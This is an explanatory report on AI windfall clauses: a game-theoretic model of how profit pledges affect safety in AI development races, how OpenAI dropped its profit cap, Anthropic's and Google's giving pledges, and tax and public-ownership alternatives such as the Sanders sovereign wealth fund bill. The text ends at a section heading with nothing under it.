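Bova and colleagues examine this possibility by adding a windfall clause to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, n companies compete to build transformative AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a company's score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster would leave every company with nothing.

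If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e. Enmity, e, measures how much companies mind losing to each other. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, companies don't care who wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the most capable one leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ, or accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. Accepting defeat is at least as good if es is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. A narrow lead or strong enmity makes the winner less safe.

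Under the clause, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Companies value a donated dollar at 1 − d of a dollar kept, whoever donates it, and the number d is called donation enmity. The expected payoffs become:

- (1 − τd)s for the winner
- [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s for each loser

Pledging a share τ of the prize shrinks the gap between winning and losing from es to (1 − τ)es. Companies then behave as if enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), so the leader can take more precautions. If companies pledge the whole prize, the gap disappears and the winner is completely safe.

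The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to give up its winnings. Companies therefore only have to compare a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

### A worked example

Bova and colleagues use a typical case with two companies, a maximum capability (μ) of 2 and enmity (e) of 0.5. With two companies, the average chance of disaster simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²), which here is 22.9%. If there is no disaster, each company is equally likely to win and receive 1 or lose and receive 0.5, an average of 0.75. Its expected payoff without a clause is therefore 0.771 × 0.75, or 0.578.

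If both companies pledge the whole prize, there is no disaster and each receives 1 − d. They gain from signing if 1 − d is more than 0.578, meaning that they value a donated dollar at more than about 58 cents. The table shows the effect of smaller pledges when companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.578 |
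| 10% | 21.2% | 0.595 |
| 50% | 13.2% | 0.672 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.800 |

Signing becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.329. Companies would then pledge everything even if they valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents, and even though they would rather see a rival win than give the money away. Stronger enmity or more closely matched capabilities also make companies more willing to sign.

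The timing problem also looks different in the model. The expected payment grows with the chance of a windfall, while the value of goodwill stays much the same, so the payment eventually outweighs it. In the model, the benefit of signing is a safer race, which grows in proportion to the chance of a windfall, as the expected payment does. If signing is worthwhile for a company when transformative AI seems remote, it is still worthwhile when transformative AI looks likely, provided no company has pulled ahead.

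### Whether a leader would want to withdraw

Companies might want to withdraw from a windfall clause once they learned who was ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would be rare, which is true for a leader with a narrow lead. Suppose the lead is 0.25 in the two-company example, so that the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause. If the leader values a donated dollar at 80 cents, a pledge of about 56% of the prize is enough to make the race completely safe, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

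A company with a large lead can be safe without a clause, so the clause only costs it money. If both companies have pledged everything, the leader receives 0.8. Without a clause, it would receive more than that whenever its lead was above 0.4, which happens in 64% of races in this example. The paper's more optimistic conclusion comes partly from averaging over all possible leads, including those so large that the leader would accept only a pledge of zero. An early clause has to be binding, because the leader would often prefer to cancel it before the race was over.

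### What the results depend on

The model's best results require companies to pledge the whole prize. Under the 2020 formula, a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product owes only about a tenth of them. In the example, a pledge of that size reduces the chance of disaster from 22.9% to 21.2%.

Companies must also care a great deal about where the donations go. A company that cared only about its own profits would value a donated dollar at close to nothing, and would pledge everything only if disaster were almost certain otherwise. The clause could appeal more to executives and shareholders who support the causes it funds, which is a reason to choose causes with wide appeal. But few investors are likely to value a donated dollar at 58% of a dollar in dividends.

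The model also assumes that companies can divide the prize, whether that means profits, market share or economic power, but the actual proposal divides only profits. If half the value of winning came from controlling the technology, giving away all the profits would be like pledging half the prize in the table, which leaves a 13.2% chance of disaster. A company that wanted to win in order to impose its values would have even less reason to slow down.

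One important competitor could block the agreement by refusing to sign, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues propose a contract that each company could sign separately. The model also assumes that the winner pays, which *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* gives reasons to doubt. If companies expect the winner to find a loophole, the clause won't make the race less intense.

### How a clause could make the race worse

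The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a clause could increase the reward for winning, at least for the people who make the decisions. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and would receive 10% of its profits without a clause. If the clause sends half the profits to charity and the executive chooses the causes, the executive receives 5% personally and also controls the donated 50%. Someone with strong political interests might much prefer this.

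The clause would also make losing worse. Rival executives often own shares in the winner through investment funds, and the clause would reduce what those shares earned. The winner would also spend trillions of dollars on causes that these executives might oppose. Donations would therefore be worth much more to the winner than to the losers, while Bova and colleagues assume in their model that everyone values them equally.

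Commenters replied that the 2020 proposal gives the money to an independent distributor. The post's author agreed, but thought that in practice company management would probably have great influence over who ran the distributor. Board oversight might not help much, since at many technology companies the founders have extra voting power or are friends with directors.

The post's main remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. One option is equal cash payments to everyone. Another is a special class of non-voting shares held by outside investors, with managers' pay independent of what those shares receive. Non-voting shares address this problem better than they address the shortage of investment, because they can take the choice of causes away from the chief executive. But the money would then go to investors, so the clause would do little for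 poor people. Paying the investors of every competing developer would more directly reduce the incentive to race, but would probably break competition law.

### Later models of AI races

Later research has not tested a windfall clause directly. The closest model of shared revenue is in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), where the developer of a general AI system and a specialist who adapts it bargain over how to divide the product's revenue. They are partners investing in the same product, so the model offers little evidence about rivals who promise to give away their windfall profits.

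Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan considers two changes, removing the contest for the commercial prize and making each company bear the full risk it creates. Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is the first change, and 65% when averaged over the two possible orders.

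These results support the idea that a smaller prize would slow the race, but the numbers come from an illustrative scenario. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes companies devote half their computing power to research, so the contest's importance is partly built into the model. In the model, restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule, which fits the condition that every competitor must sign.

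*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. When the risk of disaster is low, they race, and two evenly matched companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Bova and colleagues also found that danger makes cooperation more attractive. Companies that underestimate the danger may therefore see no reason to cooperate.

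People don't always behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Participants took more risks when they were behind or when their opponent had just taken one, and fewer when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. These exploratory findings from a simple game suggest that a clause would have to reassure the companies that are losing, which it can do only if those companies believe the winner will pay and they approve of where the money goes.

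## What AI companies have promised so far

No leading AI company has publicly adopted a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed a contract of this kind, listed an OpenAI email address for their lead author and planned further discussion with OpenAI about how to share AI's benefits, but the company has not signed it. OpenAI had already made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped what investors could earn and pledged the rest to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025. Anthropic and Google have also promised part of their wealth to the public, on looser terms.

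### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Four years later, its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and wanted to raise it from investors. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit.

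For example, TechCrunch explained at the time that the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect once it had returned $1 billion. If the investment returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive $4 billion.

OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". But OpenAI did not publish the individual caps, so outsiders could not work out when the non-profit would start to receive money. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules to let the original cap rise.

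The 2019 announcement included some protection against self-interest. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI had committed itself to the mission, with the cap as one way of pursuing it, and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

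### How OpenAI dropped the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started reviewing OpenAI's plans that October. She had a say because a Delaware attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

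In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, but announced that it would abolish the caps. The Information reported that OpenAI believed the switch to ordinary shares would satisfy a commitment to investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital. Without the caps, OpenAI could also consider selling shares to the public.

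OpenAI completed the change, known as a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. Under the terms set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation will get, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The warrant resembles the 2020 variant of the windfall clause that pays in shares.

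OpenAI argued that ordinary shares would help it raise money and hire people, and that the foundation would now gain in proportion to the company's growth. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the foundation might have waited a very long time for those resources, because investors had to receive enormous returns first.

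### What the foundation gave up

Some critics thought the foundation had sold its rights for far too little. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the foundation had previously held most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion. A former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups were more measured in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They would have welcomed the deal if the shares and warrant were worth as much as the old rights, but thought this unlikely.

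The caps were secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but a hypothetical example shows what the foundation exchanged. Suppose the caps allowed OpenAI to pay its owners $1 trillion in total before the non-profit became entitled to everything else. Suppose the non-profit also owned 2% of the company, the figure in a 2023 press report that Not For Private Gain cites. The table compares that arrangement with a constant 26% stake, leaving out the warrant.

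| Total paid to owners over time | Non-profit's share with caps | Non-profit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the foundation gets more money without the caps unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. Above that, it gets 74 cents less of every additional dollar than it would have with the caps. The recapitalization therefore gives the foundation much more if OpenAI is very successful, but much less if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the caps were meant for.

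The warrant would make up some of the difference. According to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion. If those rights are the warrant, it was worth about a fifth as much as the shares. These figures don't show how much the foundation would get from an extreme windfall.

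Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant could make the foundation favour speed when caution might be better. This is a conflict of interest, because the foundation is supposed to stop OpenAI from releasing dangerous models. But according to OpenAI, the number of shares depends on the price when the warrant expires, so a rushed release would make the warrant more valuable only if it still raised the price 15 years later. The foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate reason to want fast growth.

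### What the foundation controls

The foundation appoints and can remove all the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI accepted these terms to secure the agreement of the attorneys general, who obtained 20 concessions in all. The company must give them 21 days' notice before any deal that narrows the foundation's rights, and its senior executives must be available to meet them every quarter. The attorneys general can also go to court if the foundation's directors neglect the mission.

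The foundation's control is weaker than it looks, mainly because almost the same people sit on its board and the company's. At first, the chair of the safety committee was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI promised to add a second within a year. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

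The foundation also lost its general right to decide what happens to AGI, a power that bears more directly on lock-in. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which left open the possibility of not selling AGI at all. The foundation can still block a release on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss", but judged the final deal much better than the December 2024 plan.

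### OpenAI since the recapitalization

The foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. It began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but set no deadline when it made the promise. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site, later reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is still less than 1% of its assets, most of which are shares in a company that has not gone public.

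New investment can also shrink the foundation's share. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the foundation bought none of the new shares and had no special protection, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. The stake would probably still have gained value, because investors had valued the company at about $500 billion the previous October.

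Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* describes the verdict as removing an obstacle to a share sale. Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. The decision did not settle whether the conversion was fair to the public. Time limits on lawsuits, which could protect a windfall clause from shareholders who object late, in this case protected a company that had changed its promise.

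OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 so that the company could put safety and alignment first, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). By December, the company hoped to list in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its latest fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion, but revenue had fallen short of its targets. With that valuation and revenue shortfall, OpenAI would have found it hard to sell shares with capped returns.

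### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, relying instead on its legal form and an independent trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is binding but leaves the board great freedom. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

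Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure the board takes the company's purpose seriously. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds one special share, which pays no dividends but generally allows it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but directors it had chosen could.

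The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends partly on the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the fourth director's appointment or removal. Shareholders elect the other three directors in votes where a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes.

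The founders can also join with employees to overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the filing covers the possible loss of the trust's special share. If that happened, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit rules, but there would be no trust to replace them if they interpreted those rules too loosely.

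### Anthropic's promises to give

Anthropic's main financial promise is separate from the trust, which controls votes but not money. On October 18, 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing. The fund could support charities, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers whom AI displaces, but it may not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations.

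The fund may also grow with the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund could receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The fund's final share depends heavily on how those rises are measured. If the company's value reaches ten times the baseline and each step is a 50% rise from the previous step, the company passes five steps and the fund's total reaches 15%. If each step is half of the original baseline, the company passes 18 steps and the total reaches 41%. In either case, the board can decide not to transfer the extra shares.

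Anthropic will own the fund outright, so it will control the shares until the fund gives them away. This makes its promise weaker than OpenAI's transfer of shares to its foundation. The plan still needed shareholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company also matches share pledges from about half of its employees. Anthropic estimates that all these promises together cover about 20% of its shares, or $300 billion at the same valuation. The 2020 windfall clause would not yet have required it to pay anything. But the founders' pledge appears to be a personal commitment, with no deadline and no outside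 body to choose the causes. If each founder chooses the causes, the pledge will reduce inequality in wealth more than inequality in influence.

### Google's one per cent

Google made a similar promise when it went public in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to investors that they intended to contribute about 1% of the company's equity and profits "in some form", along with employees' time, to a new foundation. They hoped it might one day have more influence on the world than Google.

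Google gave the foundation $90 million in 2005, then moved most of its charitable work to Google.org, a division of the company. The division could invest in businesses and lobby governments, which American charities can do only within limits. Anthropic also cites flexibility as the reason for its own fund, though it has ruled out lobbying. Google.org went on to make large grants, but the original promise was so vague that it is hard to tell whether the company kept it. Boston 25 News notes that the motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in the same prospectus, was not legally binding either.

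### How the promises compare

For each promise, the table shows who must keep it, what triggers payment, who can change it and who could go to court over it. Some answers are inferences, because the companies have not published all the terms.

| Promise | Who is bound | What triggers payment | Who can change the terms | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | The for-profit company and its investors | An investor's return passes the cap | The company and investors, if the non-profit agrees | The non-profit and attorneys general |
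| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The for-profit company | Nothing for the 26%; a tenfold price rise for the warrant | The company and foundation, after notifying the attorneys general | The foundation and attorneys general |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, loosely | Nothing for the first 5%; a rise in value and board approval for more | Anthropic's board | Probably only shareholders |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder, morally | The founder's own decision | Each founder | Probably nobody |
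| Google's 1% | Nobody, legally | Nothing specific | Google | Nobody |

Shareholders are a poor substitute for an independent distributor. Delaware lets them sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance its purposes, and at a listed company they need only $2 million in shares to do so. But Anthropic's shareholders would rarely gain by forcing it to give more away. The attorneys general have a better reason to act for the public, but they are elected politicians with limited staff, and they allowed OpenAI to drop its profit cap.

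OpenAI's case also shows that a contract to share profits can be changed with the recipient's consent. The non-profit was entitled to everything above the caps, and its board unanimously approved exchanging that right for shares. A contract protects the recipient against a company that refuses to pay, but the two sides can always agree to change it. They can do so easily when the recipient's directors also help run the company and believe that it needs more capital. The legal debate about windfall clauses mostly overlooks this weakness and focuses on whether a company could break its contract, hide its profits or outspend its opponents in court.

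A windfall clause would face less of this pressure, because even at its top rate it would take only half of profits above a very high threshold, while OpenAI's cap took everything above a certain return. But a signatory that needed money before its windfall could still ask the distributor for easier terms. The distributor would need directors with no role at the company to guard against this, and the contract could require an outsider's consent to any change. OpenAI gave up its cap before the cap had produced significant money for the non-profit, and kept the parts of its original structure that the attorneys general insisted on.

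## Taxes and public ownership as alternatives

A windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it, whereas a government can make every company in its jurisdiction pay. It can tax very large profits, take shares in AI companies for a public fund, or use antitrust law and regulation to stop one company from earning so much. O'Keefe and colleagues presented the clause in 2020 as a way to supplement such measures, not replace them. In 2026, US senators, the Trump administration and AI companies proposed plans for sharing the industry's wealth.

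### Taxing very large profits

A windfall tax is an extra charge on profits far above the normal level. A government could enact the 2020 windfall function as a tax, and each company would owe the same amount as if it had signed a windfall clause. But no company could refuse, legislators could change the rates at any time, and the money would go to one country's treasury.

O'Keefe and colleagues see two main advantages in a tax. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide who should pay and who should benefit than a company and its chosen distributor. A state also has more power to collect the money.

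*The Windfall Clause* (2020) makes a mostly political case against relying on taxes. It argues that governments were unlikely to tax AI profits and share the proceeds with the whole world, but that companies might sign a promise that earned them goodwill. It also warns that if legislators waited until a company had earned a windfall, the company could spend enormous sums lobbying against the tax. A tax enacted early would partly avoid this problem, though a later legislature could repeal it, and the company would have a strong incentive to lobby for repeal.

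Some economists think governments shouldn't tax corporate profits. The tax reduces the income of every shareholder, including people with modest savings, and workers seem to bear a small part of it. Taxing rich shareholders directly would target wealth more precisely. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the windfall clause has the same flaw, but reply that few companies could earn a windfall, so it is easier to get promises from them than from everyone who might own their shares. This is a better defence of the clause than of a corporate tax, because a government can tax rich people without their consent.

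### Which part of AI to tax

In theory, the least harmful tax is one on economic rent, which is profit beyond what investors need to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a company invests $100 billion, its investors require a 10% return, and it earns $30 billion a year. The rent is $20 billion a year. A 50% tax on rent takes $10 billion and leaves investors with a 20% return, so they would still invest.

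A token tax instead charges for each small unit of text that a model processes. If a company spends $95 to provide $100 worth of AI services, a charge equal to 10% of sales is twice its profit, so it has to raise prices or stop selling. But a tax office can measure usage more easily than rent, and a company can't avoid the charge by moving profits abroad on paper.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists other things that could be taxed, including capital income, personal wealth, robots and AI chips. It also cites research showing that taxing AI may become better than taxing traditional capital once office workers are worse off in the labour market than manual workers.

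In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that taxes can discourage harmful uses of AI, compensate the people who bear the costs, and pay for government oversight. Tax offices already know how to audit companies, so a tax could start sooner than a new system of safety rules. The hardest problem is deciding what counts as AI. For example, it is unclear whether an AI tax should cover the electricity a search engine uses to produce results that may later help to train a model. Companies could also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

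Faivre and Cen also describe an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas for taxing automation. A company that replaces its workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the workers then spend less at other businesses. Each company ignores this loss to the others, so together they automate too much. The argument justifies a tax even if no company ever earns a windfall.

So far, lawmakers have acted mainly on local costs. Virginia's legislature approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax could help residents with higher power bills, but it would collect little of a windfall because a company's profits can grow much faster than its electricity use.

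To stop foreign owners of AI from buying up a country's capital, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recommends a levy on the value AI produces, taxes on robots and wealth, and measures to keep computing infrastructure in the country. This package holds foreign ownership to about half of the capital stock. Paying the tax revenue directly to citizens produces the lowest inequality but builds no public savings. Saving it in a sovereign wealth fund returns more of the economy to domestic ownership but reduces inequality less in the near term.

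### Why antitrust law might not apply

Antitrust authorities have broken up very large companies before, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause would matter less if an AI monopoly were broken up too. But American law forbids anticompetitive conduct, such as conspiring with suppliers to shut out a rival, rather than size, so a company that took over the market by building better AI than anyone else would not have broken antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the "mere possession of monopoly power" is lawful, because the hope of charging high prices encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

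An AI monopoly could easily arise this way. Suppose it costs $100 billion to develop a leading model and very little to serve each additional customer. One company can supply the whole market after spending that amount once, while five competitors would spend $500 billion between them. The company with the most customers can charge the lowest price and still cover its costs, so its rivals may give up even if it does nothing wrong. Breaking it up would mean either paying for development several times over or leaving each successor with a fraction of the budget.

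Congress could change the law, or regulate the company's prices as governments often do with electricity suppliers. Lower prices would benefit customers in every country, which a national tax would not. They would also reduce what a signatory owed under a windfall clause. Breaking up the company could reduce that amount more, since five equal companies in the earlier example owed about an eighteenth as much as one large company.

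O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause could make regulation easier, because a company that gives away part of its profits has less to spend on lobbying, and the organisations that receive the money could lobby on the other side. The first reason is weak, since at the 2020 rates a signatory would keep most of its windfall. The second is stronger, since even a small share of such profits would pay for a lot of lobbying.

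### Buying shares for the public

The 2020 report also considers a "Sovereign Automation Fund", in which a government or non-profit would buy shares in AI companies on behalf of a large group, perhaps everyone in the world. Members would receive dividends and votes that they could not sell. Companies would get used to the arrangement before they became enormously rich, and new investors would know from the start what share of the profits they were buying. Unlike the clause, which distributes only money, the fund would also give people some control over AI.

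The main drawback is that large stakes in leading technology companies are extremely expensive. Directors can also resist with a "poison pill", which typically lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one investor's stake passes a limit, often 10–15%. O'Keefe and colleagues think the structure of some companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would prevent a fund from buying a meaningful share of control. A fund that actively managed stakes in several competitors might also break antitrust law.

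A government could avoid these obstacles by passing a law that required companies to hand over shares.

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed such a law on June 18, 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would impose a one-time tax, paid in new shares, that would give the government half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government. An investor with a 10% stake would then own 5%. The company would also have to give the government one new share for every share it later issued to anyone else, including its employees.

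The tax in the Sanders bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A signatory to the 2020 windfall clause would owe nothing until its yearly profits reached about $117 billion. Because the tax is based on sales instead of profits, it would also cover companies that lose money. It would reach the chipmakers and cloud providers that a clause for AI developers would miss, but not the ordinary businesses that profit by replacing workers with AI.

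The bill also creates a sudden jump in what companies owe, which the windfall function avoids. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. Paying each person $1,000 would therefore use nearly all the money and leave little for health care, education and housing, which the bill also mentions. The payout would equal only about 3% of the almost $12 trillion that US workers earned in 2024, according to Prospect.

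It is also unclear where the fund would get the cash. The government would receive shares, and the Senate bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell them. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, a fifth of what it needed. It could choose to sell shares or borrow. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired the bill, preferred a fund that keeps its shares and can borrow against them, according to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*.

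A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need some private shareholders' support to pass one. Its directors would promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profits. This arrangement could restrain a company trying to entrench its values, but it could also help a government entrench its own.

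Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. This would break up companies without requiring proof of misconduct, but it would only divide AI from businesses such as online retail or advertising, so a company with a monopoly in AI would keep that monopoly.

### Norway's fund and the comparison with oil

Sanders cites as a precedent the fund that Norway set up in 1990 to invest its oil and gas revenue. Prospect reports that the fund now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and owns over 2% of all European shares. A $7 trillion fund would be worth only about $20,000 per American.

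Norway has shown that a democracy can save much of a windfall for decades. Alaska's fund, which also comes from oil, is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to live on the payments. According to the Senate bill, its yearly dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Norway uses its oil income to buy shares in thousands of companies around the world, so its savings would keep much of their value if demand for oil collapsed. It also limits itself to 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would start with only AI shares. He told AP, in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies* (2026), that the public would lose no money if the AI bubble burst. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their price halved, a $1,000 payment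 would fall to $500.

Oil also stays in the ground until someone extracts it, even if it is taxed, whereas new AI models exist only if investors keep paying for them, and developers can work in other countries. The bill would still tax an American company that moved its legal headquarters abroad but kept its management or most of its shareholders, but it could not stop people from starting new companies elsewhere.

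Finally, Norway began with oil, which it could sell for cash. Leading AI developers have large revenues but have not shown that they can make lasting profits. A public fund might therefore own half of several of these companies and receive no dividends for years.

### Voluntary stakes in AI companies

President Donald Trump has discussed public ownership without a compulsory tax. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on June 5 Trump proposed making the public partners in the AI revolution. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in government-backed accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

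OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). If this fund covered the same companies as the Sanders bill, it would be a tenth the size of the bill's fund, and a 5% payout would give each American about $100 a year.

The government has already acquired shares in other industries. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts deals with 41 companies. Fifteen of the deals are complete, four are partly complete and 22 have only been announced. A formal sovereign wealth fund would need Congress's approval, so the administration has made each deal separately. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but none in a developer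 of leading AI models.

In November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* reported that he had made no decision.

### Proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Senator Kelly

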